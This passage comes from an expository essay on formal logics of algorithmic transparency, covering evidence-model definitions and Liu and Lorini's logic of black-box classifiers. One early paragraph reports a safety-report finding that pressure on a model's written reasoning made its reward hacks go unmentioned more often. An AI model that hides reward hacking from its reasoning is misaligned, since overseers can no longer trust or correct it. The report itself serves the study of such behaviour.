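The problem also arises in other models where the agent has the same evidence sets at every world, because the three conditions then hold either at every world or at none. If α or *p* fails at a world she cannot rule out, that world might be the actual one, and the algorithm would be just as transparent to her there. The conditions guarantee that she is right only if α and *p* hold at every world in the model, and in that case she already knows both for certain.

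A language model's written reasoning can be misleading evidence about its procedure, just as an old manual can. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning cut the frequency of hacking-related terms by 61%, while the share of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on that reasoning would increasingly have had evidence for the wrong procedure.

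This fits poorly with Kubyshkina and Petrolo's statement that their definition must take special care over justification in order to exclude Gettier cases, where a justified belief is true only by luck. The user above is not a Gettier case, because her belief about the photographs is false, but a small change makes her one. Suppose the photographs at *w* do show one person, and add a third world *u*, where the program compares hair and the photographs show two people. Her evidence sets are now {*w*, *v*, *u*} and {*v*}. She still satisfies all three conditions, and her belief that the photographs show one person is now true, but only by luck, because it rests on the manual's false description of the program.

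Requiring α and *p* to be true would not exclude luck. She might have picked up the manual of a different program that happens to compare bone structure too. As Baltag and colleagues put it, "simply adding factivity to justified belief cannot yield knowledge". They require the justification itself to be correct, and the same requirement can be applied here. For the procedure, the agent would need an evidence set that contains the actual world, with α holding at every world in the set. For the output, she would need a justification that contains the actual world. The user with the old manual then fails on both counts, because {*v*} does not contain the actual world *w*, though she would pass if *v* were actual.

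But under this repair, the user cannot tell whether the program is transparent to her, because she has the same evidence at *w* as at *v*. At *w* she wrongly believes that it is, because her evidence leaves open only *v*, where the program is transparent to her.

The best reason for keeping a non-factive notion is that an agent can tell when it applies. If a hospital tells its doctors to rely only on programs that are transparent to them, a doctor can follow the rule only if she can tell which programs qualify. Under the original conditions she can, at least if she is never wrong about what evidence she has. Kubyshkina and Petrolo could add that their definition requires justification, not truth, and that people often have good reasons for false beliefs. Someone who has read the official manual and heard nothing against it has done all that could reasonably be expected. Requiring the output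 to be true would also make a program opaque whenever it made a mistake, even to someone who could see exactly how the mistake happened.

The last point is a good one, but it concerns only the output. Someone with a false account of the procedure cannot see how the mistake came about. The other points show that the user with the old manual is not to blame for her error, not that the program is transparent to her. Humphreys' definition, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo set out to adapt, is about what an agent *knows* of a process, and nobody can know that a program compares bone structure when it actually compares hair.

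It seems better, then, to require that the agent's evidence for the procedure be correct and that she have a true belief about what the program returned, whether or not that output was right. On this version, the program is opaque to the user with the old manual, and the faulty dog classifier is transparent to the programmer who sees why it mistook a cat for a dog.

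## Does the definition fit a trained classifier?

In Kubyshkina and Petrolo's models, a procedure is a bare symbol, and nothing connects it with the input or the output. A year later, they revised the logic with Giuseppe Primiero to fit machine learning. The three say that the earlier version treated justification for the input and the output in a way that was too idealised and too simple, and that it could not represent the inner structure of an algorithm.

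The definition in words stays the same, but the revision changes what counts as each component and which formulas express the justifications.

### The parts of a trained classifier

Petrolo and colleagues consider classifiers produced by *supervised learning*, where a program learns from labelled examples. The input is the *test set*, the new photographs to label. The procedure consists of the labelled examples, called the *training set*, and the model. The model consists of parameters, hyperparameters, a target (the property to classify for, such as being a dog) and a mathematical function that evaluates the input with respect to the target. The output is the labelled test set.

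Petrolo and colleagues use "parameters" for the features that the classifier takes into account and "hyperparameters" for the significance of each feature. Engineers will find this odd, because they usually call the numbers that training adjusts "parameters" and the settings they choose beforehand, such as the number of layers, "hyperparameters". "Features" is a clearer word than "parameters" for what the classifier takes into account.

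Counting the training set as part of the procedure improves on the earlier paper, which treated ignorance of the training images as input opacity. But none of the new formulas include the training set or the significance of the features, so a user can satisfy every formal condition without knowing anything about the training images. The logic includes only three parts of the inner structure that Petrolo and colleagues describe: the features, the target and an unanalysed "process".

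### The new conditions

The earlier models could represent only whole statements, such as "the photographs show one person". First-order logic can also represent individual things, their properties, and claims about all of them. A first-order evidence model keeps the worlds and evidence sets and adds a domain *D* of data points, here the photographs that someone might submit. At each world, the model specifies which photographs have which features. The operators for evidence, belief and knowledge work as before, but can now apply to any formula.

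In the dog classifier, *P*₁(*x*) means that the head in photograph *x* passes for a dog's, and *P*₂(*x*) and *P*₃(*x*) mean the same for the nose and the whiskers. If *a* is the photograph of the cat, the correct description of its features is *P*₁(*a*) ∧ ¬*P*₂(*a*) ∧ ¬*P*₃(*a*). Let *M*(*a*) stand for this description, and let *R*(*a*) stand for the statement that the process takes *a*, with those features, to the target. The conditions for transparency are then:

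| Component | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| input | ¬*K*¬*M*(*a*), for each photograph *a* in the test set | she does not know the correct description to be false |
| procedure | ∀*x*□*R*(*x*) | for every photograph in the domain, she has evidence of the process |
| output | ¬*B*¬*R*(*a*), for each photograph *a* in the test set | she does not disbelieve the result |

Petrolo and colleagues' model of a transparent classifier has two worlds, the actual world *w* and another world *v*. The domain contains the cat *a* and a second photograph *b*, which has all three dog-like features. The agent's evidence sets are {*w*, *v*} and {*v*}, so only *v* is compatible with all her evidence. At *v*, both photographs have their correct features and *R* holds of both. She can't rule out the correct description of the cat, because it is true at *v*. She has evidence for *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*), because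 both hold throughout {*v*}. She does not disbelieve the result for the cat, because *R*(*a*) is true at *v*.

They then change the model in three ways, so that the classifier becomes opaque:

- **The input condition fails** if *P*₁(*a*) is false at both worlds, because the agent then knows that the correct description is false. Petrolo and colleagues suggest that she may be unaware that the program looks at heads, or convinced that a cat's head cannot pass for a dog's.
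- **The procedure condition fails** if *R* holds of *a* but not of *b* at *v*. Both evidence sets contain *v*, so she has no evidence about *b*. She may know how the program evaluates the cat, for instance, but have no evidence about how it would evaluate a wolf.
- **The output condition fails** if *R*(*a*) is false at both worlds. The program has labelled the cat "dog", and this contradicts what she believes.

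### Satisfying the conditions through ignorance

Petrolo and colleagues do not test their conditions on any other agents. Doing so reveals several problems that their paper does not discuss.

Someone who has never heard of the program and can rule nothing out has only the trivial evidence set. Her worlds include every way the cat's features might be and every way the program might treat it. The correct description is true at some of these worlds, so she does not know it to be false. Her evidence leaves open some worlds where *R*(*a*) is true, so she does not disbelieve the result. According to the formulas, her ignorance gives her a justification for both the input and the output. The program still counts as opaque to her, but only because she has no evidence for the procedure.

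The input condition is no harder for better-informed agents to satisfy. The correct description of a photograph is presumably the one that is true in the actual world. Nobody can know that a true statement is false, so nobody can fail the condition. Petrolo and colleagues make it fail only by treating *P*₁(*a*) as false at both worlds, including the actual one, although they say that the cat's head does pass for a dog's.

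Their two explanations for this failure concern false belief and unawareness rather than knowledge. One agent is wrongly convinced that a cat's head can't pass for a dog's, while the other hasn't ruled anything out because she is unaware that heads matter. Requiring an agent to believe the correct description, *BM*(*a*), would exclude both of them, since neither believes it, and would also exclude the person who has never heard of the program.

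The output condition has a different problem. It follows from the procedure condition in every finite model. As we saw earlier, one piece of evidence for a statement is enough there to stop the agent believing its negation. The procedure condition gives her evidence for *R*(*a*), whichever photograph *a* is, so she can't believe ¬*R*(*a*), and the output condition holds. This is why the procedure condition also fails in Petrolo and colleagues' example of output failure. If *R*(*a*) is false at both worlds, she can't have evidence for it.

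In finite models, then, transparency is equivalent to the procedure condition alone, which is awkward because the definition's three components are supposed to be irreducible to one another.

### Evidence for each case, but not for the rule

The procedure condition has its own weakness, which comes from the order of its symbols. ∀*x*□*R*(*x*) requires evidence for each photograph, possibly different each time, whereas □∀*xR*(*x*) requires a single piece of evidence that covers all the photographs.

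Suppose two colleagues tell the agent how the program works. One says it applies the process to the cat *a* but treats the dog *b* in some other way. The other says the reverse. Both are wrong, because the program doesn't apply the process to either photograph.

| World | *R*(*a*) | *R*(*b*) | Evidence sets containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (actual) | false | false | the whole space |
| *u* | true | false | {*u*}, the whole space |
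| *v* | false | true | {*v*}, the whole space |

She satisfies the procedure condition because she has evidence for *R*(*a*), which holds throughout {*u*}, and evidence for *R*(*b*), which holds throughout {*v*}. Her evidence forms two scenarios, one leaving *u* open and the other leaving *v* open, so she does not disbelieve *R*(*a*) or *R*(*b*). If she also knows the features of both photographs, she satisfies all three conditions.

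But she doesn't *believe* that the program applies the process to the cat, or that it applies the process to the dog. She even knows that it doesn't apply the process to both, because *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*) are not both true in any world of the model. It is hard to see in what sense the program is transparent to her.

The principle that would take us from ∀*x*□*R*(*x*) to □∀*xR*(*x*) is the *Barcan formula*, named after Ruth Barcan Marcus. Pacuit (2007), in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, uses a lottery to show how it can fail. For each player, it is highly probable that she will lose, but it need not be highly probable that everyone will. He also states that for a fixed, finite domain with more than one member, the formula is valid only if the intersection of any two pieces of the agent's evidence is also a piece of her evidence. Evidence models are designed without this requirement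 because people's sources often conflict.

The converse holds, because evidence that covers all the photographs also covers each one. For *K* and *B*, the order makes no difference in these models.

The simplest repair is to require □∀*xR*(*x*). This may be too strict, because it would exclude a user who learned about cats from one reliable source and about dogs from another, even if the sources didn't conflict. Requiring *B*∀*xR*(*x*) instead would let her combine the two sources and still exclude the user whose colleagues contradict each other.

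In the same example, the formula for the output condition conflicts with Petrolo and colleagues' explanation of it. They say the result must hold at some world in the intersection of *all* scenarios. The formula requires only that *some* scenario leaves open a world where the result holds. The agent with two colleagues satisfies the formula but not the explanation, because no world belongs to both {*u*} and {*v*}.

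Adopting the explanation would make the output condition independent again, but it would have a serious drawback. Two conflicting pieces of evidence always produce scenarios with no world in common, so an agent who accepted two conflicting weather forecasts as evidence would have no justification for the output of any program.

### Neither opaque nor transparent

Petrolo and colleagues call a classifier transparent if the agent has all three justifications for every photograph in the test set. A classifier is therefore not transparent if she lacks at least one justification for *some* photograph, but their printed definition of opacity requires her to lack at least one for *every* photograph.

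This makes no difference if the test set contains a single photograph, as in their examples. But if the agent in their example of input failure submits both photographs, and everything else is as in the transparent model, she lacks a justification for the input *a*, because the cat's head doesn't pass for a dog's at either of her worlds. She has all three justifications for *b*, so the classifier isn't opaque to her by the printed definition, but it isn't transparent to her either, because of *a*.

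In the definition of opacity, Petrolo and colleagues surely meant "for at least one" rather than "for all", since they say that lacking any one justification is sufficient for opacity. Making that change is much better than keeping the printed definition and calling a classifier transparent whenever it isn't opaque. Under that alternative, an agent who submitted a thousand photographs could be wrong about the features of 999 of them, and the classifier would still be transparent to her.

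### A process that relates a photograph to a sentence

The abbreviation *R*(*a*) hides a more basic problem. Written out in full, it is

*R*(*a*, *P*₁(*a*) ∧ ¬*P*₂(*a*) ∧ ¬*P*₃(*a*), *T*(*a*))

where *T* is the target. This treats the process as a relation between three things: a photograph, a statement about its features and a statement about the target. In a first-order model, relations hold between members of the domain, and this domain contains only photographs. The models therefore give the expression no truth value. It is a bit like writing "Ann is taller than it is raining".

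Even if we ignore the grammar, the expression does not show which label the program returned. *T*(*a*) appears in it both when the agent accepts the result and when she rejects it because the program has called a cat a dog. The procedure condition also has to describe every photograph with one formula, although *a* and *b* have different features. Petrolo and colleagues put a "±" in front of each feature to mean "whichever is correct for this photograph", but the signs in a formula that begins with "for all *x*" can't change from one photograph to the next.

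All of this can be repaired with ordinary first-order logic. Let *C*(*x*) mean that the program labels *x* "dog", and keep *T*(*x*) for the claim that *x* really shows a dog. If the program requires a dog-like head and a dog-like nose, its rule is

∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ↔ *P*₁(*x*) ∧ *P*₂(*x*))

This statement is true at some worlds and false at others, so an agent can know it, believe it or have evidence for it. It works for photographs with any combination of features. A wrong label is also easy to translate as *C*(*a*) ∧ ¬*T*(*a*), which means that the program labels *a* as a dog when it isn't one. An agent can believe this even about a program that is transparent to her.

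The rule also connects the components, which neither version of the logic does. If the agent believes the rule and believes that the cat has a dog-like head but not a dog-like nose, then she believes that the program will label it "not dog". If we require her justifications to be correct, as the example of the user with the out-of-date manual suggested we should, then correct justifications for the photograph's features and for the rule give her a correct justification for the label.

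A separate condition for the output would then be unnecessary. Dropping it seems to lose little, since someone who knows a program's input and what the program does with it can work out the output. Real people can't always do this, but these models already assume that agents draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. The definition could keep three components if the output were the claim that the photograph really shows a dog, but then the program would again be opaque to a programmer who sees exactly why it made a mistake.

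This repair only partly serves the aim of Petrolo and colleagues, who wanted to represent the inner structure of machine-learning systems. A rule of this kind describes which labels the program gives, but leaves out the training set and the computation that produces the labels. Representing those would require more predicates or a different kind of model.

### Which version is stronger?

The two versions apply their operators to different statements, so we can't compare them directly. But we can compare the operators by applying both sets to the same statements:

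| Component | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| input | she knows it | she does not know it to be false |
| procedure | she has evidence for it | she has evidence for each case |
| output | she believes it | she does not disbelieve it |

In a finite model, each of the 2022 conditions implies the 2023 condition next to it, but none of the converses holds. The implications hold because an agent who knows something does not know it to be false, and one piece of evidence for a rule is evidence for each of its cases. An agent's beliefs are also always consistent in finite models, so she never believes both a statement and its negation.

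The difference is large, because two of the three opaque algorithms that Kubyshkina and Petrolo model are transparent by the standards of 2023. In the model with the missing input, the data are present at the actual world, so the agent does not know them to be absent. In the model with the missing output, her evidence leaves open two worlds where the output is true, so she does not disbelieve it. The third algorithm, for which she lacks evidence of the procedure, stays opaque.

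Weaker conditions have advantages. A user no longer fails them just because she can't rule out that an engineer swapped an image last night. A doctor who consults a program because she has no idea what is wrong with a patient can't be expected to believe the diagnosis already, and it seems unfair to call the program opaque to her for that reason alone. The new output condition also fits Kubyshkina and Petrolo's original description of output opacity as a conflict with the agent's beliefs, and their verbal explanation of *B* actually describes ¬*B*¬.

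Not disbelieving something doesn't justify accepting it. Someone with no view about whether a photograph shows a dog disbelieves neither "dog" nor "not dog", so if not disbelieving were enough, she would have a justification for each answer. The 2022 version's requirement for the input is too strong, and the 2023 version's requirements for the input and the output are too weak. Belief based on evidence falls between these and is a more plausible standard for both the input and the output.

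Weakening the conditions also does nothing to exclude the user with the out-of-date manual, who already satisfied the stricter ones.

### The missing axioms

The next step proposed at the end of both papers is to give a system of axioms for reasoning about opacity and prove it complete with respect to evidence models. No such paper seems to have appeared. Neither the list of recent publications on the University of Milan's *Kubyshkina Ekaterina* page nor the bibliography *Mattia Petrolo*, which runs to 2024, includes one. The three researchers' next joint paper, from 2024, is about trust in AI.

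Some of the tools already exist, including the completeness theorems Pacuit lists for several first-order logics with a single operator. One theorem covers operators like □, for which evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever follows from it. Tanaka (2025) extends results of this kind to logics with rules that take infinitely many premises. These theorems don't cover how evidence, belief and knowledge interact, which causes most of the difficulty in evidence logic.

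For a fixed, finite set of photographs, however, no new proof is needed once the process relation is repaired. In such a set, "Every photograph has a dog-like head" means the same as "*a* has a dog-like head, and *b* has a dog-like head", and so on through the list. If we replace each claim about a single photograph with its own letter, we get formulas of the evidence logic that van Benthem and colleagues have already proved complete and decidable. Opacity needs no further axioms, because it abbreviates a longer formula.

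With no limit on the domain, the language includes all of first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid, so a complete set of axioms would not make the language's logic decidable. This hardly matters for the dog classifier, because with three yes-or-no features it can distinguish only eight kinds of photograph, even if there are infinitely many photographs.

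## How can partial knowledge of a classifier be represented?

The rule ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ↔ *P*₁(*x*) ∧ *P*₂(*x*)) gives the dog classifier's label for every photograph. Few users know that much about a program. A user may know only that the classifier never labels a photograph "dog" unless the head looks like a dog's, which leaves several rules possible. Liu and Lorini designed their logic of black-box classifiers to represent such partial knowledge. The logic represents knowledge without using evidence sets, but it replaces the bare symbol for a procedure with a function that assigns labels.

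Logicians usually describe a classifier with yes-or-no features by a formula of propositional logic, such as "head and nose". The formula is either true or false of each photograph, so it determines every label and describes exactly one function. Liu and Lorini conclude that propositional logic can represent only *white boxes*, classifiers whose function the agent fully knows.

If we add a letter for the label, a propositional formula such as "if dog, then head" can partially describe the program. But such a formula can only restrict the label of each photograph separately. It can't express that two photographs get the same label, whichever label that is, or that improving a conference paper never turns an acceptance into a rejection. People often know such things about a program without knowing its rule.

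### Instances and candidates

A model in Liu and Lorini's logic is a pair (*S*, Φ). *S* is a set of instances, each described by the features it has and lacks. Φ is a set of functions, each of which labels every instance in *S*. These *candidates* are all the functions that fit what the agent knows, and one of them is the classifier's actual function. If there is more than one candidate, she can't tell which is the actual one, and the classifier is a black box for her.

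The two rules for the dog classifier that first illustrated possible worlds already form a small model of this kind. The four kinds of photograph make up *S*, and the two rules, "head alone" and "head and nose", make up Φ. If we arrange them in a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each rule, a formula is true or false at a cell, that is, for one instance and one candidate. The logic has two basic operators:

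- □_Iφ is true if φ holds for every instance, with the classifier fixed (every cell in the column).
- □_Fφ is true if φ holds for every candidate, with the instance fixed (every cell in the row).

The second operator, □_F, expresses what the agent knows about the classifier. Let t(dog) mean that the program labels the photograph "dog". The cat has a dog-like head but not a dog-like nose, so the two candidates label it differently and □_F t(dog) is false. For a photograph with neither feature, □_F ¬t(dog) is true. Combining the two operators gives □_F□_I(t(dog) → *head*), which is true in this model, so the user knows that the program never labels a photograph "dog" without a dog-like head.

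A third operator, [*X*], holds the features in *X* fixed. [*X*]φ is true if φ holds for every instance that has the same values for those features as the present one, again with the classifier fixed. If the actual rule is "head alone", then [{*head*}] t(dog) is true of the cat, because changing its nose would not change the label. If *X* is empty, [*X*] is the same as □_I. Liu and Lorini define [*X*] in terms of □_I, but the definition needs a clause for each combination of the features in *X*, so it needs 1,024 clauses if *X* has ten features.

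The operator □_F assumes that all the features of the instance are known. Someone who can see only some of them knows less, and □_F[*X*]φ expresses what she knows, where *X* contains the features she can see. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* gives an example in which the function is known and only the instance is uncertain. A bank's program accepts applicants who are employed and either male or property owners. A woman who owns her flat forgets to say whether she has a job. The label is then uncertain, but it is certain that the program will accept her if she is employed.

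### Laws and computation

Both basic operators obey the laws of S5, the standard logic of knowledge. For □_F, this means that the agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows, that whatever she knows is true, and that she knows what she does and does not know. The other axioms are about classifiers. Every instance has exactly one label, and instances with the same features have the same label under any one function. An instance's features are the same under every candidate. The order of □_I and □_F does not matter: the agent knows that something holds for every instance exactly when, for every instance, she knows that it holds. In the evidence models, by contrast, an agent could have evidence about each photograph without having evidence for a rule that covered them all.

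Liu and Lorini prove that these axioms are sound and complete when there are finitely many features. With infinitely many, no finite formula can list all the features of an instance, so they drop the axiom about instances with the same features. The logic is still complete because a formula mentions only finitely many features. If two instances agree on all of those but get different labels, we can suppose they differ in some feature the formula leaves out.

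They also ask how hard it is to decide whether a formula is *satisfiable*, meaning true somewhere in at least one model. For a fixed, finite set of features, the time needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. They prove this by noting that the number of models is fixed, so a computer can check the formula in each. But this check is impractical even with four features and two labels, because there are then 65,536 functions and so 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ sets of functions, a number with 19,729 digits.

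Liu and Lorini showed in 2022 that, with infinitely many features, the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can verify a correct guess in exponential time. They hoped to improve this bound to NP, where verification takes only polynomial time, as other logicians had done for related logics. Amgoud, Lorini and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Data-driven AI by Argumentation and Persuasion*, give the same upper bound and add that the problem is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. This lower bound rules out any polynomial-time method. The hoped-for improvement would require NP to contain all problems solvable in exponential time, which hardly anyone believes.

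The difference probably comes from the uncertainty about the function, since the same problem for white boxes is NP-complete. In *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems*, Lorini (2022) suggests looking for easier fragments of the language. For instance, statements about which explanations an agent knows need □_F and □_I to alternate only once.

### Nineteen ways to select papers

Liu and Lorini's main example is a program that accepts or rejects papers submitted to a conference. It considers four yes-or-no features: whether the paper is significant, original, clearly written and properly anonymised. An author who has submitted a paper knows only three things about the program:

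- It accepts any paper that has all four features.
- If it accepts a paper, it also accepts any paper that has the same features and more.
- It rejects any paper that is not anonymous.

Four features give 16 kinds of paper, and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible classifiers. Knowing that the program accepts a paper with all four features halves this to 32,768. The anonymity rule settles eight more labels, which leaves 128 classifiers. Only 19 of these also satisfy the condition that adding a feature never turns an acceptance into a rejection. This is because 20 rules about significance, originality and clarity satisfy that condition for anonymous papers, and the author can exclude only the one that rejects everything.

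The most lenient of the 19 candidate classifiers accepts every anonymous paper, and the strictest accepts only papers with all four features. Another accepts anonymous papers with at least two of the other three features.

Propositional formulas about single instances cannot single out the 19 functions that the author considers possible. A formula that restricts each label separately either settles a label or leaves both options open, so the number of functions it allows is always a power of two, and 19 is not. The closest such description of her knowledge lists the nine labels she knows and allows 128 functions. She can rule out 109 of these because each gives some paper a worse label than it gives a weaker paper.

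### Known and unknown explanations

A *prime implicant* for a label is a smallest combination of feature values that guarantees it. "Smallest" means that if we leave out any one of the values, some instance with the remaining values gets a different label. Writing λ for the combination and ⟨*Y*⟩φ for "φ holds for some instance with the same values for the features in *Y*", the definition is

PImp(λ, *x*) = □_I(λ → (t(*x*) ∧ ⟨λ − *p*⟩¬t(*x*) for each feature *p* in λ))

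where λ − *p* stands for the features in λ other than *p*. An *abductive explanation* of an instance's label is a prime implicant that is true of that instance:

AXp(λ, *x*) = λ ∧ PImp(λ, *x*)

Suppose the program in fact accepts papers that are anonymous and either original or clear. Then "original and anonymous" and "clear and anonymous" are both prime implicants for acceptance. If a paper is significant, original and anonymous but unclear, only "original and anonymous" explains its acceptance. A paper with all four features has both explanations.

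These are *objective* explanations, which depend only on the actual function. An explanation is *subjective* if the agent knows that it is an explanation. Liu and Lorini define subjective explanations by putting □_F in front of the objective ones, which gives □_F PImp(λ, *x*) for the whole classifier and □_F AXp(λ, *x*) for a particular instance.

If *S* is finite, every label has an objective explanation. With finitely many features, we can find an explanation by shortening the full description of the instance, as we did for the dog classifier. If there are infinitely many, we start instead by picking, for each other instance, one feature that distinguishes it from ours. The resulting list is finite and fits only our instance, so it guarantees the label, and we can shorten it in the same way. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, call this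 result the principle of sufficient reason, after Spinoza's claim that there is a reason for everything.

The principle can fail even for a white box if there are infinitely many instances. Suppose a classifier accepts an instance that has all of infinitely many features, but rejects any instance that lacks exactly one. No finite list of features can guarantee acceptance, because an instance could have every feature on the list and still lack one that isn't on it.

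For a black box, the principle can fail with only a few instances, as it did for the photograph of the cat. Liu and Lorini's example is the badly written paper. If the program accepts anonymous papers that are original or clear, "original and anonymous" explains the paper's acceptance. If it accepts anonymous papers that are significant, "significant and anonymous" does. Neither explanation guarantees acceptance under both rules, and all three features together are more than either rule requires, so the author knows no explanation.

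But she doesn't know the label of this paper either, since 5 of the 19 candidates reject it, and nobody can know why a program accepted a paper without knowing that it did. A paper with full marks is a better example, because she knows that the program accepts it. Under the most lenient rule, its anonymity is the whole explanation, while under the strictest rule the explanation needs all four features. So she knows the label and knows that it has an explanation, but she doesn't know any particular explanation of it.

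She does know why the program rejects papers that are not anonymous. All 19 candidates reject them, and none rejects everything, so "not anonymous" is a prime implicant for rejection under every candidate. Liu and Lorini make this point about the badly written paper, but they print the formula for an explanation of that paper's own label, which is false because the paper is anonymous. They must mean the global formula, □_F PImp(¬*an*, 0), where *an* is anonymity and 0 is rejection. "Not anonymous" is the only prime implicant she knows, since any other would have to hold under both the most lenient and the strictest rule.

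| Kind of paper | Number of kinds | Candidates that accept it | Does she know the label? | Does she know an abductive explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not anonymous | 8 | 0 | yes | yes |
| anonymous, no other feature | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| anonymous, one other feature | 3 | 6 | no | no |
| anonymous, two other features | 3 | 14 | no | no |
| full marks | 1 | 19 | yes | no |

### How much does a missing explanation matter?

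In a smaller example from Lorini, Bob applies for a loan. He has a good salary, but he is not an EU citizen and has no permanent job, and the bank's program rejects him. He knows that it accepts everyone with a permanent job and rejects everyone who has neither a permanent job nor a good salary. From these two rules and his own rejection, he can work out the label for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. The exception is an EU citizen with a good salary and no permanent job.

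Two possibilities remain. If the program also rejects that applicant, its decision depends only on whether an applicant has a permanent job, and the explanation of Bob's rejection is "no permanent job". If it accepts her, the explanation is "no permanent job and no EU citizenship", because Bob would have been accepted without a permanent job if he were an EU citizen. Bob therefore knows no abductive explanation of his own rejection, and the only fact he lacks is the program's decision on the other applicant.

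This verdict seems harsh, because Bob knows that lacking both a permanent job and EU citizenship guarantees rejection, whatever his salary. He just doesn't know whether citizenship matters. Amgoud and colleagues call a combination that guarantees the label but may include unnecessary features a *weak* abductive explanation. An agent who knows the label of an instance with finitely many features always knows a weak explanation, because the full description is one. She can then shorten it as far as her knowledge allows. Bob can remove his salary, but the author whose paper got full marks can't remove anything, so her only explanation for the acceptance is the full list of the paper's features, which is unhelpful.

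Knowing why can therefore be defined in two ways. Under the stricter definition, the agent must know that every feature in the explanation is needed, so she can know a label without knowing any explanation for it. Under the weaker one, she need not know this, and knowing why adds nothing to knowing the label. The stricter definition seems better for deciding whether a classifier is transparent, since Bob is ignorant of something that bears on his case, though the weak explanation may still be all he needs.

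Bob may also want a *contrastive explanation*, which is a smallest set of the instance's feature values such that reversing all of them would change the label. Under both candidates, he would have got the loan if he had had a permanent job. Putting □_F in front of the definition, as before, we can therefore say that he knows a contrastive explanation of his rejection, although he knows no abductive one. He knows what to change, but not which of his present circumstances were enough to get him rejected. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) builds on the white-box version of this logic, where one looks for the instances with a different label that differ from the actual one in the fewest features.

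Abductive explanations have another weakness, which affects white boxes too. If *S* leaves out impossible instances, an explanation may cite a feature that the program never checks. Suppose a program offers a course to everyone without a degree, and everyone with a degree has finished school. For an applicant who didn't finish school, "did not finish school" guarantees the offer, and it is a single feature, so it counts as an abductive explanation. Amgoud and colleagues exclude such cases by rejecting any explanation if another covers all the same instances and more.

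### Unseen instances

Partial knowledge often consists of the labels someone has seen so far. Representing it without candidate sets, by keeping a single function and restricting *S* to the instances she has seen, can produce prime implicants that contradict each other. Amgoud and colleagues give an example with seven days, described by whether there was a vacation, a concert, a meeting or an exhibition, which a classifier labels "hiking" or "no hiking". Among these days, all those without a vacation are labelled "no hiking", and all those without a meeting are labelled "hiking". Both patterns are prime implicants relative to the seven days, none of which lacks both a vacation and a meeting. But on any day that lacks both, the patterns contradict each other.

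With candidate sets, *S* contains all 16 kinds of day. The agent knows seven labels and the other nine are open, so there are 2⁹ = 512 candidates. She no longer has contradictory explanations, but she can't give an abductive explanation for any of the seven labels she has seen. For example, she knows that a day with a meeting and no vacation gets "no hiking", because she has seen all four kinds of such days, but she doesn't know whether both conditions are needed. The same is true of every combination she knows to be sufficient.

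This is an instance of a general trade-off. Amgoud and colleagues report that methods that generate prime implicants from only some of the instances can't guarantee both that an explanation always exists and that explanations never conflict. They count this among the limits of LIME and Anchors, two widely used tools for explaining individual predictions. In Liu and Lorini's models, explanations never conflict but may be missing. This is the right choice for a logic of knowledge, since two contradictory rules can't both be known.

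### Four grades of transparency

Liu and Lorini do not define transparency, but their models let us distinguish four things an agent might know about a classifier. The numbers below are for the author with 19 candidates and Bob with two.

| What the agent knows | Condition | The author | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| the label of an instance | □_F t(*x*) | 9 of 16 kinds of paper | 7 of 8 kinds of applicant |
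| why an instance has its label | □_F AXp(λ, *x*) for some λ | 8 of 16 | 4 of 8 |
| a global rule | □_F□_Iφ, where φ is not a logical truth | yes | yes |
| the function | Φ has one member | no | no |

An agent who knows why an instance has its label also knows the label. She knows a global rule too, because the same explanation applies to every other instance with the features it mentions. For example, when she learns why the program rejected one non-anonymous paper, she learns why it rejects all eight kinds of non-anonymous paper.

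The author can know a global rule without knowing any labels. If she knew only that more features never hurt, 168 candidate programs would remain. These include one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, so she wouldn't know any paper's label. The rule would still be useful, because she would know that making her paper clearer can't hurt its chances.

If the agent knows the label of every instance, only one candidate is left, so she knows the function. If there are finitely many instances, she then also knows why each has its label. Bob is missing only one label, but without it he doesn't know the reason for three of the labels he does know, including his own.

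Humphreys required an agent to know all the relevant elements of a process. If the label of every instance is relevant, a classifier is transparent to her only when she knows the whole function. This is demanding, since a program would stay opaque to an author who didn't know how it labels a single kind of paper that nobody ever submits. If she asks only about her own paper, knowing why it got its label is a more sensible standard. Knowing only the label is too little, because anyone who receives the rejection letter knows that.

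### What the models omit

In *A logic of "black box" classifiers*, Liu describes a black box as a system whose inner working is opaque to people, but the logic represents only uncertainty about which labels the system gives. One program might count a paper's good features, while another looks the paper up in a list of 16 answers. If their labels agree, they are the same candidate, and someone who has memorised the list knows everything about either program that the logic can express. Liu's logic specifies what the function does but includes no procedure. Kubyshkina and Petrolo treated the procedure as a separate component, although they did not say what it does. Amgoud and colleagues describe later work that treats a classifier with internal layers as a causal model, which would make it possible to distinguish the two programs.

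The logic also has no operator for belief, so it can't represent an agent who is wrong about the classifier. Suppose the conference dropped its anonymity rule last year and the author hasn't heard. Her 19 candidates all reject papers that are not anonymous, so the actual program is not one of them. No model of this kind allows that, because the candidate set must include the actual function. A second set of functions, without this requirement, could represent what she believes. It could also represent the false beliefs of the user with the out-of-date manual, which caused serious problems for the definitions based on evidence.

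The models also don't show how likely each candidate is. Of the 19 candidates, one accepts an anonymous paper with no other good feature, and 14 accept an anonymous paper with two other good features. In both cases, the logic represents the author only as not knowing the label. She would probably feel more hopeful about the second paper, and with good reason, but these counts are not probabilities. To treat them as probabilities, she would have to assume that all 19 rules are equally likely, and conference organisers surely prefer some rules to others.

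Each model represents only one agent. The editor who wrote the selection rule has one candidate and the author has 19. We can describe each of them in a separate model, but we can't express that the author knows that the editor knows the rule. Liu and Lorini planned to give each agent her own relation of uncertainty between functions, so that the logic could describe people exchanging information about a classifier. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) combines knowledge with counterfactuals and time in systems of several agents, each of whom can observe only certain facts. A logic with several agents could express that the author knows the editor can explain her rejection, even though she can't explain it herself, which would give her a reason to ask.

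## What must an agent learn for an opaque classifier to become transparent?

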